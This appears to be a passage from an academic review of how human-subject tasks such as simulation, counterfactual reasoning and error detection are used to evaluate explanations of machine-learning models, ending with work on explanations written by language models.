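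The earlier results from Lage and colleagues make that less likely. Across six experiments, their participants answered four or six questions of each type and again did worst on the counterfactual ones. This supports the claim that scores depend on the task. But neither study found that the tasks ranked explanations differently, so neither supports using several tasks on the grounds that a single one might favour the wrong explanation.

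## Why raw scores on different tasks cannot be compared directly

In the restaurant study, people without explanations scored 0.82 on error detection, 0.73 on simulation and 0.52 on counterfactual questions. These scores alone don't show that people were better at spotting the system's mistakes than at predicting its choices, because scores also depend on how easy the answers are to guess, how many steps each answer takes, and when and how quickly people answer. Waterschoot and colleagues published averages, standard deviations and times that give a rough idea of how much some of these factors matter. The corrected scores and predictions below are calculations from those numbers, not results they reported.

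### Correcting for guessing

The usual correction assumes that people either know an answer or pick at random. If they know a share $k$ of the answers and the chance level is $g$ (0.5 for a question with two options, 0.25 with four), their score $p$ will on average be

$$p = k + (1-k)g \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, applies the same correction to exam marks. Someone with 25 right and 12 wrong answers to five-choice questions loses three marks, because a person who guesses wrong 12 times would normally also guess right three times.

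To apply this to the restaurant scores, we need to know how many options the questions had. Waterschoot and colleagues say only that the simulation and counterfactual questions had "four or more". Seven is also plausible for simulation, because seven restaurants were still available to the group. The table shows both four and seven options for each task.

| Explanation | Error detection, 2 options | Simulation, 4 options | Simulation, 7 options | Counterfactual, 4 options | Counterfactual, 7 options |
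|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Text | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Text and chart | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Without explanations, correcting for guessing erases error detection's nine-point lead over simulation if the simulation questions had four options, and puts simulation ahead if they had seven. With text explanations, error detection stays ahead in both cases. The tie at 0.64 is imprecise because the correction also magnifies sampling error, doubling it for a two-option question. These data are compatible with a real difference of ten points in either direction.

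The counterfactual gap is much more robust. The correction can only lower a score, so the corrected counterfactual score is at most 0.52, regardless of the number of options. If there were at least four options, the corrected simulation score is at least 0.64.

### What the correction leaves out

Frary calls "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, because people often know enough to rule out some options. Suppose an exam candidate can eliminate one of the four choices on each of 15 questions and guesses among the other three. On average, they'll get five right and ten wrong, which leaves them with 1⅔ marks after the correction even though they knew none of the answers.

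Partial knowledge could raise scores a lot in the counterfactual task. In the example with three friends, people who could rule out two of the four changes would score 0.50 by guessing between the other two, or 0.33 after the correction, which is close to the 0.36 in the table. But if everyone in the restaurant study had answered this way, about a quarter would have got both counterfactual questions right and about a quarter would have got both wrong. The actual shares were about 39% and 35%, so probably some people knew how to do the task and others mostly didn't.

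Misunderstanding can push scores below the level expected from guessing. In the salary study by Papantonis and Belle, nobody in three of the four groups correctly answered the question about one person's most important feature. Correcting for guessing would give those groups a score below zero, which makes no sense as the share of answers they knew.

People who know the rule can also slip, for example by adding up the ratings incorrectly. The DINA model, which *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Random Guessing Behaviors* describes, allows for this. It divides people into those who have all the skills that a question requires and those who lack at least one. People with the skills answer correctly unless they slip, and the others are right only when they guess well. If $s$ is the chance of a slip, the share of people with the skills is

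$$m = \frac{p-g}{1-s-g}$$

With a 10% chance of slipping on every task and four options for simulation and counterfactual questions, the scores without explanations become 0.80 for error detection, 0.74 for simulation and 0.42 for counterfactuals, so error detection is again the highest. Nobody knows the true slip rate, and it may well be higher on questions with more arithmetic.

According to Frary, another reason multiple-choice scores are higher than scores on questions with no options is that people can recognise answers they couldn't have produced. No formula predicts how much this helps, so researchers would have to set comparable questions with and without options and measure the difference.

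### Is a counterfactual question two simulations in a row?

In the simplest version of Waterschoot and colleagues' idea about repeated simulations, people must get two simulations right to answer each counterfactual question. If each simulation independently succeeds with probability $a$, both succeed with probability $a^2$.

| Explanation | Simulation score | Squared | Actual counterfactual score | Estimated share with both simulation questions right | Counterfactual time ÷ simulation time |
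|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 2.2 |
| Text | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Text and chart | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 2.3 |

The squares are within two points of the actual scores in two of the three groups. The questions also took about twice as long to answer, as expected if people did twice the work.

But squaring the average treats everyone as equally likely to succeed. Someone who has worked out the rule will usually get both simulations right, and someone who hasn't will often get both wrong. Based on the averages and standard deviations, an estimated 61% to 69% of people got both simulation questions right. The counterfactual scores are 9 to 15 points below that. Having to do two simulations may therefore account for part of the gap, but the counterfactual questions seem to have been harder than two ordinary simulations.

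The text group fits the squaring rule worst. Its simulation score was eight points higher than the no-explanation group's, so its counterfactual score should have been 12 points higher, but the difference was only two. This could be chance, since the shortfall from the predicted 0.66 to 0.54 is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. If the shortfall is real, one possible reason is that knowing the system's rule helps people pick a restaurant without helping them decide which change to try.

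The times also fit a different method, in which people try the four listed changes one at a time and stop when one alters the recommendation. They would need one, two or three simulations, depending on where the right option is. They would never need a fourth, because after three failures only one option remains. The average is $(1+2+3+3)/4 = 2.25$ simulations, which fits the times as well as two does. Counterfactual questions may also take longer to read, and Waterschoot and colleagues put an attention check on the page with the first one, which may have added some seconds.

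Other studies don't follow the squaring rule consistently. In a user study in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), people who had seen explanations were right 84.1% of the time on each of two simulation questions and 75.0% on the counterfactual task, slightly better than the 71% the rule predicts (84.1% squared).

In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people judged meals and medicines for aliens, and they did worse on counterfactual questions than a similar rule predicts. They could answer these questions by verifying the recommendation before and after the change and comparing the results. Two wrong checks cancel out, so with verification accuracy $v$ the expected score is $v^2 + (1-v)^2$. Based on estimates from the six experiments, someone who gets 90% of simulation questions right would get 91 to 96% of verification questions right, and two checks in a row would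 then give 84 to 92% on counterfactual questions. The estimated counterfactual scores for the same person are only 62 to 86%, below the prediction in all six experiments. Something besides the number of steps must have made these questions hard, perhaps having to keep two versions of the same case in mind.

### Ceilings, floors and uneven scales

Researchers learn little from a task that almost everyone gets right. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* uses the term discriminating power for a test's ability to spread out people's scores. A test loses this power when scores bunch at the top (a ceiling effect) or at the bottom (a floor effect).

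By the same kind of estimate as before, about 72% of people who saw no explanation in the restaurant study got both error-detection questions right. An explanation could not have raised their scores, however much it taught them. The equivalent figures are 61% for simulation and 39% for counterfactual questions. Guessing also narrows the range of scores. People who guess on a yes-or-no question average 0.5, so the average can only rise from 0.5 to 1 as understanding improves.

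This also complicates comparisons between groups. Suppose engineers beat lay people by 97% to 94% on error detection and by 75% to 50% on counterfactual questions. The larger gap on the counterfactual questions does not by itself show that engineers are especially good at counterfactual reasoning. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, warn that a pattern like this may only reflect a difference in the tasks' discriminating power. The engineers might have had a large advantage on error detection too if the questions had been harder.

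The problem remains even when scores are in the middle of the range. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) points out that psychologists use the share of correct answers to learn about something else, such as how much information a person has stored. Equal differences in the share of correct answers need not correspond to equal differences in what psychologists want to learn about. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two increases are equal when measured in speed but not when measured in travel time.

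Text explanations in the restaurant study show the same problem. Compared with no explanation, they raised simulation scores by eight points and error-detection scores by nine, so the benefit looks about equal. After correcting for guessing, with four options for simulation, the gains are 11 and 18 points. Text multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.6 on simulation and 2.2 on error detection. The scores can't show which scale best measures understanding, so they can't show whether text helped more with one task than the other. Rohrer and Arslan note in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that this problem affects outcomes with only two values, such as answers marked right or wrong.

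### The particular questions

Researchers can make any of the three tasks easier or harder without changing the system. In the example with three friends, restaurant A has a total rating of 11, B has 9 and D has 5. If the screen wrongly recommends B, people may have to add up the ratings to notice, but if it recommends D, they can see at a glance that nobody likes it. Researchers can also make a counterfactual question easier by removing a tempting wrong option, such as the one where a friend gives D a 5.

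One solution is to match the questions across tasks. Lage and colleagues wrote simulation, verification and counterfactual versions with the same logical structure but different observations about the alien. People needed all three observations in each question to answer it. The versions still aren't fully equal, because the counterfactual one also requires people to think through a change.

### Order and speed

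Participants may improve with practice or get tired, so a task's position in a study can affect its score. Waterschoot and colleagues list simulation first, then counterfactual questions, then error detection. If participants answered in that order, practice could explain some of error detection's lead. Task order is less likely to explain the low counterfactual scores, because steady improvement or tiredness would not make the middle task the worst. Varying the order between participants would remove most of the doubt about its effect.

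Two people with the same understanding can also get different scores because one is more careful. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a model of quick decisions in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold. With a higher threshold, people answer more slowly but are right more often. People adding up restaurant ratings also have to decide when to stop checking, though that task takes much longer than the decisions the model describes.

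Pay and time limits can both influence when people decide to answer. Lage and colleagues observe that crowd workers who finish sooner earn more per hour. In the early trials that had time limits, people answered as time was running out rather than risk missing the question.

People spent the longest on the counterfactual questions and still did worst on them, so speed alone doesn't explain the restaurant results. But some may have given up after two minutes on a question they could have answered in four. A one-minute limit on every question would probably have widened the gap between counterfactual and error-detection scores, because it would have cut off many more counterfactual answers.

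### When the same problems distort a ranking

Most of these factors can change the size of a gap between explanations without changing which one scores best. Frary points out that when everyone answers every question, correcting for guessing leaves people in the same order, so the average scores of different explanations stay in the same order too. Extra steps also preserve the order if they follow the squaring rule. Explanations that score 90% and 80% on simulation would score 81% and 64% on a task with two simulations in a row, which widens the gap from 10 points to 17 but keeps the same explanation ahead.

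This is why differences in how tasks rank explanations can be more informative than differences in score levels. In the earlier invented example, the rule in words was better for simulation, while the chart was better for the counterfactual task. Loftus showed that stretching or squeezing a scale can't undo a reversal like this, as long as higher scores stay higher.

However, that guarantee doesn't apply when a distortion affects the readers of one explanation more than the readers of another. A bar chart might let people rule out the restaurants with the shortest bars even if they don't know the system's rule. If that left two of four options, they would score 50% by guessing, while people who knew equally little but had a text explanation would score 25%. Chart readers could then score higher than text readers on the multiple-choice task but lower on a task where they have to make the change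 themselves. Response bias can also change which explanation gets the best score on error detection.

A single question can have the same effect if one explanation contains the answer. When each person answers only two questions of a type, that question could raise the group's average by up to 50 points. A long explanation might also tire its readers more by the last task, or leave them less time for the tasks if there is a limit. Randomising the task order would spread the tiredness across tasks, but it wouldn't help people who ran out of time.

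Ceiling effects push scores so close together that chance can decide the ranking, though they don't reverse it by themselves. In the restaurant study, about 90 people saw each kind of explanation. With groups of that size and error-detection scores as varied as those of the text and chart groups, an explanation that was truly one point better would score lower than the other nearly 40% of the time.

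## Explanations that help on one task and not on another

If the same explanation worked best on every task, designers could choose between explanations using whichever task was cheapest to run. The studies of restaurants and aliens found no case where one explanation beat another on one task but lost to it on a different task, but the explanations they compared were much alike. Other researchers have compared explanations that give people quite different information, and two teams have tried to predict which explanation will suit which task.

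### Five kinds of explanation and two kinds of prediction

Hase and Bansal compared LIME, Anchor, prototypes, decision boundary and composite explanations. Decision boundary shows a series of edits that turns the original input into one the model classifies differently. Composite combines the other four methods. The researchers collected 2,166 responses from 39 tests. In ten of the tests, the students had already been tested with another method. About half the responses concerned film reviews, and the rest concerned personal records, from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows how much students' accuracy changed after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% margins of error.

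| Method | Simulation | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the 9.5-point gain is statistically significant (p = 0.032). Even if none of the explanations had any effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong more than a quarter of the time.

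Prototypes look as if they helped with the counterfactual task and not with simulation. The gap between the two changes is 12.2 points. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error on that gap is

$$\sqrt{9.59^2 + 8.55^2} \approx 12.8$$

so the data fit anything from no gap at all to one of 25 points. The same students took both tests, which could make the true margin somewhat narrower or wider.

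The comparison with LIME is just as uncertain. LIME scored 8.3 points higher than prototypes on simulation and 4.3 points lower on the counterfactual task. That is a change of 12.6 points with a margin of error of about 19, so the reversal is only suggestive. Prototypes also come with their own classifier, so some of the difference from LIME may be due to the models rather than the explanations.

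Averaged over the five methods, explanations added 0.2 points on simulation and 6.1 on the counterfactual task. LIME was the one method that helped more on simulation, and only slightly. The overall gap may exist mostly because students could see explanations during the counterfactual test but not during the simulation test, rather than because the tasks require different kinds of reasoning. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them beside the input. In the forest experiment described earlier, feature weights stopped helping once they were removed from the screen, so whether people can see explanations during the test can matter more than anything in the table above.

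The type of data seems to matter about as much as the type of task. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the personal records but by 1.0 on the film reviews. Prototypes raised it by 1.7 points on the records and 3.7 on the reviews. So the ranking of the two methods also changed between datasets, although these estimates are just as imprecise.

### Editing fake hotel reviews

Arora and colleagues found a much larger difference between tasks. Their 173 participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was the simple linear model mentioned earlier, and the other was BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to this job. Each person saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they first guessed how the model had classified it, then had up to three minutes to edit it to flip the classification without changing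 what it said about the stay.

There were five groups of about 25 people for BERT. One saw no explanations. In the other four, explanations appeared after the guess on training reviews:

- LIME highlights
- highlights from integrated gradients, a method that scores each word by tracing how the output responds as the input moves from a neutral starting point to the actual review
- highlights from a linear "student" model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, and which agreed with it on 88.2% of reviews
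- the same student highlights, plus a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with genuine reviews and the 20 most strongly associated with fake ones.

| Explanation during training | Guessed BERT's output correctly | Flipped in training | Flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
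| Student highlights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Student highlights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. Yet with the word list no longer on screen, people who had seen it flipped 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanations. A researcher who used only the simulation task would have concluded that the list was useless.

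Imprecise measurement is unlikely to be the reason. Arora and colleagues estimate that the list changed simulation accuracy by between −6.9 and +3.6 points. Correcting for guessing on a two-option question doubles the upper figure to about 7 points, still below the range of 10.8 to 26.6 points for flipped reviews. However, the simulation score includes guesses from early in the training, before people had learned much, so it may understate what they knew by the end.

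This is strong evidence that the effect of an explanation can depend on the task, but weaker evidence that the effect can reverse. The group with the list guessed slightly worse than the group with only the student highlights (55.7% against 60.5%), though that gap could be due to chance.

Part of the difference probably comes from live feedback. During both training and testing, the screen showed BERT's current classification and confidence as people edited a review. Participants made seven or eight edits per review on average, so someone who remembered that a word was on the "genuine" list could insert it, see whether BERT's confidence fell, and try another if it didn't. They didn't need to know how much the word affected the classification or how it combined with the rest of the review. In the simulation task, they had one guess and got no feedback until they had made it.

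Feedback alone can't explain the gain, because people without explanations also got feedback and flipped only 12.4% of the reviews. But feedback may have made the list usable. An editing task without feedback would show how much people could do with the list alone. It would also be closer to the slider task with wine and mushrooms, in which people had to commit to one change.

Participants used what they had learned in the test, where 18.2% of their insertions and 17.3% of their deletions involved words from the list. Those in the LIME group also followed its highlights, making two thirds of their first substitutions in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. But changing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than changing words picked out by integrated gradients or the student model.

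Arora and colleagues recommend that future studies use editing tasks, because their simulation scores didn't distinguish between the explanations. This is a good reason to add an editing task, but less clearly a reason to drop simulation, since a user who has to anticipate a model's output can't try seven versions of the input.

### Plausible matches that failed

In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study of wine and mushrooms, described earlier, people with flowcharts did worse than people with weights at changing outputs on wine, and not significantly better on mushrooms. These results don't support the idea, which the researchers raise when they introduce the flowcharts and weights, that rules might suit counterfactual questions because a rule states the cut-off at which the output changes.

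Neither dataset had an explanation that was better for predicting outputs but worse for changing them. A designer who tested only one task could still have chosen the wrong explanation. With the explanations on screen, predictions about wine gave no clear reason to prefer weights, and attempts to change the output for mushrooms gave no sign that flowcharts were better for predicting it.

The flowchart's cut-offs may have caused the problem on wine. People with flowcharts made smaller changes than people with weights, probably because they aimed just past a cut-off they had read or remembered. In the earlier simulations, the cut-offs for wine often differed from the points where the network's output changed, so relying on them could be worse than knowing only roughly which direction to change a value.

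*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) studied a system that recommends papers to read. According to Waterschoot and colleagues, global explanations were better for identifying both papers the system shouldn't have recommended and papers it had wrongly left out, while local and global explanations together were more helpful for explaining how to improve the recommendations. The researchers who ran the study had reasonably expected local explanations to be better for spotting the wrongly recommended papers and global explanations to be better for spotting the missing ones. The prediction about missing papers seems almost certain to be right, because a paper that never appears has no local explanation.

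### What each task requires people to know

These results make more sense if understanding consists of several pieces of knowledge and each task requires some of them. People learned from the word list which words push BERT toward one label or the other, which is useful for editing a hotel review to flip BERT's prediction. But they learned very little about how all the words in a review combine, which they need to know for simulation.

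One of Hase and Bansal's film reviews shows a similar mismatch. The edit of the "bittersweet" review switched the output to negative, but nothing in LIME's explanation of the original suggested that it would. The explanation listed five words, including the three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91 in favour of "positive". The decision-boundary explanation showed a different set of edits that would have made the output negative, which doesn't tell people whether this edit would too.

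People can also come to a test with false beliefs that only some questions expose. In the example with three friends, restaurant A has ratings of 4, 4 and 3, B has 3, 3 and 3, C has 2, 3 and 2, and D has 1, 2 and 2. The system recommends the restaurant with the highest total. Suppose a participant believes that it recommends the restaurant with the highest single rating. This belief is plausible, since Waterschoot and colleagues list that rule, called "most pleasure", among those often used for group recommendations.

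When asked which restaurant the system will recommend, this participant looks for the highest rating, finds a 4, and correctly answers A. When shown B as the recommendation, they notice that A has a 4 and B doesn't, and correctly call it an error. In the counterfactual question, they choose from four changes. Cutting friend 1's rating of A from 4 to 1 seems to make no difference, because friend 2 still gives A a 4. Raising friend 1's rating of D from 1 to 5 gives D the highest rating in the table. They choose the change to D's rating, but the correct answer is the change to A's.

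This person reasoned correctly about the counterfactual but applied the wrong rule. They got the first two questions right because the wrong rule happened to give the same answers as the right one. A researcher might wrongly conclude that they can simulate the system and detect its errors but can't reason about counterfactuals.

Different questions would have produced the opposite result. Suppose friend 1 had given D a 5 from the start. D's total would be 9 and A's would still be 11, so the system would recommend A, but the participant would predict D. They would also accept D if the researcher showed it as the recommendation. A counterfactual question, however, could fail to reveal the participant's mistaken belief. Suppose instead that friend 2 had given A a 3, which lowers A's total to 10. If friend 2 then raises B's rating from 3 to 5, B has both the highest total, 11, and the highest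 single rating. The participant will pick this answer correctly if the other three options only slightly lower the ratings of losing restaurants.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, original ratings | A | A |
| Error detection, original ratings, B shown | Wrong | Wrong |
| Counterfactual, original ratings | Cut A | Raise D |
| Simulation, D has a 5 | A | D |
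| Error detection, D has a 5, D shown | Wrong | Right |
| Counterfactual, A has a total of 10 | Raise B | Raise B |

The choice of questions can also make an explanation seem to help on some tasks and not others, even when it teaches people the same thing. Suppose a sentence about total ratings corrects the false belief. It would raise scores only on the counterfactual task if people were asked the first three questions in the table, but only on simulation and error detection if they were asked the last three.

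Counterfactual questions may still reveal false beliefs more often, at least when they list several options. A simulation question covers one set of ratings, while a counterfactual question with four options covers four altered sets. A false belief goes undetected only if it gives the same results as the real rule on all four. If that is the reason, a simulation test with more questions, or better chosen ones, would catch many of the same mistakes.

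### Letting a neural network take the test first

Researchers can't run a user study for every combination of explanation and task. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to choose which combinations to test. The method, SimEvals, trains a neural network on what a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation, together with the correct answers to the task. If the trained network can't answer new questions correctly, the explanation probably doesn't contain the information the task requires, so there is little point in showing it to people.

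One of their tasks was a counterfactual one about furniture. Participants saw an item's height, length and price, and judged whether the price would rise if the item were longer. Each question used a different pricing model, so they couldn't simply learn one formula. In half of the models, the price was approximately

$$\text{price} = 30 + (h - h^*)^2 - (l - l^*)^2$$

where $h$ is the height, $l$ is the length, and $h^*$ and $l^*$ are fixed numbers that changed from question to question. In the other half, the two squared terms had opposite signs. In the version shown here, the price rises with length up to $l^*$ and falls after that.

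Suppose $l^*$ is 12.5, and compare an item of length 11.5 with one of length 13.5. Making the first item longer raises its price, and making the second longer lowers it. LIME's weight for length is roughly the slope at each item, +2 for the first and −2 for the second, so its sign shows which way the price would move. SHAP instead compares the item's length with typical lengths. Both items are one unit from 12.5, so if lengths are spread evenly from 7.5 to 17.5, both get the same SHAP value, about +7.3. Someone who sees only that value can't tell whether making the item longer would raise or lower its price.

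In another task, participants saw plots explaining a model's predictions for 1,000 people and judged whether its training data had a fault. The model predicted incomes, and in some versions the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38. This happens in practice when people fill in missing data carelessly. A sudden jump at 38 would probably be easier to see in SHAP's contributions than in LIME's slopes.

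The researchers tested both tasks on people recruited online, with 20 in each group. Everyone practised on 15 questions and then answered 15 more, on which guessing would get about half right. The explanations included the curves from a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

| Explanation | Furniture: people | Furniture: network | Data fault: people | Data fault: network |
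|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% | 99.7% | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 64.9% | 67.4% | 100% |
| GAM | 45.7% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 100% |
| None | 48.6% | 60.3% | 40.7% | 67.3% |

LIME beat SHAP by 28 points on the counterfactual task but lost by 19 points on the data fault task. Both differences were statistically significant, so the evidence for this reversal is much stronger than for the one between LIME and prototypes. The network also correctly identified the best explanations for each task.

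The network's accuracy didn't predict how well people would do. With LIME, the network answered 93% of the furniture questions correctly after four examples. People averaged 69.4% after 15, and their scores varied widely. Chen, Johnson and colleagues think many participants worked out how to use the LIME scores but others never did.

The reversal shows that the ranking of explanations can change between tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens. The researchers chose the furniture task because others had already argued that SHAP values don't tell people what will happen if a feature increases. Looking for faulty training data also differs from judging whether a single output is wrong. The two tasks used different data, models and numbers of explanations on the screen, any of which could have affected the ranking.

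For ordinary simulation, the check against human results is weaker. The network did better with LIME than with Anchor, and better with either than with no explanation, and the researchers report the same order for Hase and Bansal's students. But the human figures they use match the students' results on personal records, which combine the simulation and counterfactual tests. The network could also see the explanation of the input it was tested on, including LIME's own predicted output, while the students saw no explanations during the simulation test. When the researchers gave the network only LIME's weights, its accuracy ranged from 86% to 96%, depending on the number of training examples. With SHAP it ranged from 94% to 99%, because SHAP values add up to the model's output. These results suggest SHAP is better for simulation and LIME for the furniture question, but Chen, Johnson and colleagues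 didn't test that comparison on people.

### Faithful, sparse and robust explanations

Nofshin and colleagues object that a contest between named methods doesn't explain why one of them won. LIME did best in the furniture study and prototypes did best in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, which leaves a designer with a new task no wiser. They therefore compared explanations by their properties. All of their explanations were feature weights, but they could be:

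- faithful, meaning that the weights closely reproduce the model's output around this input
- sparse, meaning that most of the weights are zero
- robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar weights.

These properties can conflict. Suppose a patient's risk score depends on one measurement as $f(x) = x + 2\sin(3x)$, which rises overall but wiggles. At $x = 1$ the slope is about −4.9, so a faithful explanation would show a negative weight, while a robust explanation would ignore the wiggles and show a positive one. If the measurement goes up from 1 to 3, the score rises from about 1.3 to 3.8, so only the robust explanation leads to the right answer. With furniture, the local slope was what people needed, because the curves were smooth and the question was about a small increase. The best explanation for a counterfactual question can depend on how large the change is.

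Nofshin and colleagues also used simulated participants, but theirs were simpler than the neural network in SimEvals. Each was a decision tree that could make at most two checks in a row, using numbers rounded to one significant figure, to imitate people's limited memory and patience. After training on ten examples, the simulated participants did best on the counterfactual task with robust explanations. On simulation, they did equally well with faithful and sparse explanations, but better with sparse ones when they could use only two features. Faithful explanations were best for a third task, judging whether a model had used a feature it shouldn't, such as an applicant's gender, because a sparse explanation may leave out a feature with a small but real influence.

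The researchers then recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, and gave them the same tasks, presented as medical cases about aliens. To imitate limited attention, they put one simulation group under time pressure. Of the 17 differences between pairs of explanations that the simulated participants had produced, seven were statistically significant among real participants, and none was significant in the opposite direction. Under time pressure, none of the five predicted differences was significant among participants as a whole.

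The study had a median of ten people per group, so it could easily have missed real effects. When the researchers looked only at the better-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 differences were significant. This suggests that the predictions hold for people who work out how to use an explanation, but keeping only the best scorers also makes scores within each group more alike, so differences between groups reach significance more easily. The researchers had also chosen many of the test questions because the simulated participants got them right with the best explanation and wrong with the others, so the effects are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions.

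It is also hard to tell from these results which explanation suits which task, because the study with real people used a different kind of model for each task. The counterfactual task used a model with an overall trend and wiggles, the simulation task used one in which only one or two features mattered for any given case, and the forbidden-feature task used one with wiggles and no clear trend. Robust explanations might have done no better on the counterfactual task if that task had used the simulation task's model. The simulated participants tried every combination, and for them the best explanation depended on the model as well as the task.

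Some of the strategies participants wrote down don't fit the idea that an explanation helps by supplying the knowledge a task requires. Three people multiplied the weights by the measurements and added up the results, a method suited to simulation, on a task that called for a different one. On the counterfactual task, people with robust explanations often did well by ignoring them and working out from the ten examples which measurements raised the risk score. People with faithful or sparse explanations could have done the same but did so less often. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that the robust explanations were easier to ignore because they hardly changed from case to case, which left people free to study the examples.

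## Testing explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which people can read without first learning what a SHAP value is. But it generates these explanations the same way it generates any other text, with no guarantee that they describe how it reached its answers. LIME's weights at least come from running the model on altered inputs. A language model's explanation may be a sensible argument for its answer but give readers little idea of how the model will answer the next question.

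Researchers mostly study two kinds of explanations written by language models. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a post-hoc explanation, the model justifies its answer after giving it.

### How the tasks change

Explanations in ordinary sentences often reveal the answer, so researchers have to test people on questions other than the one explained. A researcher can change the income on a loan application and leave everything else alone, but a question in plain English has no list of features to adjust. Someone has to decide which other questions count as related, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

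*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points out that a language model may give different answers and explanations for the same input. Even someone who understood the model as well as possible would therefore get some predictions wrong. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, so researchers should collect answers to the follow-up questions under the same conditions as the original answer.

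The error-detection task is the same as for other explanations, but a language model's explanation of its own output is often an argument that the output is right. This can persuade people to accept wrong answers, as in the earlier study of exam problems by Palod and colleagues.

### Turtles and sharks

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for explanations written by language models, called counterfactual simulatability. An explanation does well if people can use it to infer how the model will answer related questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to consider pork belly hard to find there too, but it answered "no" when asked whether it was.

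The researchers had language models write up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation. People then inferred the model's answer to each one or said that they couldn't. Let $C^*$ be the set of $n$ questions for which they could infer an answer. Precision is the share of those inferences that match the model's actual answers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbb{1}\left[h(x') = f(x')\right]$$

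where $h(x')$ is the inferred answer to question $x'$ and $f(x')$ is the model's answer. Generality measures how varied the questions are. It is one minus their average similarity, taken over all pairs:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''}\alpha(x', x'')$$

where $\alpha$ is a measure of similarity between two questions. One of the measures that Chen, Zhong and colleagues used divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in both, ignoring common words such as "can" and "do".

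Both scores depend on which answers people think they can infer, and people disagree about this. For example, a model answered that a monkey would not outlive a human on average, and explained that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. The follow-up question was "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some people thought they could infer the model's answer because the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't because the explanation doesn't give lifespans for turtles or sharks.

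The table adds three invented follow-up questions, along with invented answers from the model.

| Follow-up question | Answer a reader infers | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can humans outlive monkeys? | Yes | Yes |
| Do monkeys live 60 years? | No | No |
| Do humans live 60 years? | Yes | Yes |
| Can turtles outlive sharks? | "Yes" or can't tell | No |

Readers who can't infer the answer to the question about turtles leave it out. Their other three inferences are all correct, so precision is 1. The first question shares one word in six with each of the next two, and those two share three words in five with each other. The average similarity is 0.31, so generality is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69.

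Readers who know that turtles live a long time may infer "yes". The explanation's precision then falls to 3/4. The turtles question shares one word in five with the first question and none with the others, so average similarity drops to 0.19 and the explanation's generality rises to 0.81.

To reduce such disagreements, Chen, Zhong and colleagues told people to infer an answer only if the explanation and the original answer logically implied one. People could use general knowledge to fill gaps. This doesn't fully settle the turtles question, since people know different things about them. Relying on general knowledge can also make an explanation look worse than it is. Some sharks live for centuries, so a model that compared lifespans as it had explained could still answer "no".

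### Early results

Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. It did not differ clearly between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations.

Nobody predicted the answers without seeing an explanation, so these figures don't measure how much the explanations helped. The content of an explanation did matter. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that a bad explanation can mislead people, but a good one might still add little to what they would have guessed without one.

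People's ratings of the explanations for factual correctness and coherence had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). The raters agreed with each other much more, with a correlation of 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the model easier to predict.

### Summaries and medical advice

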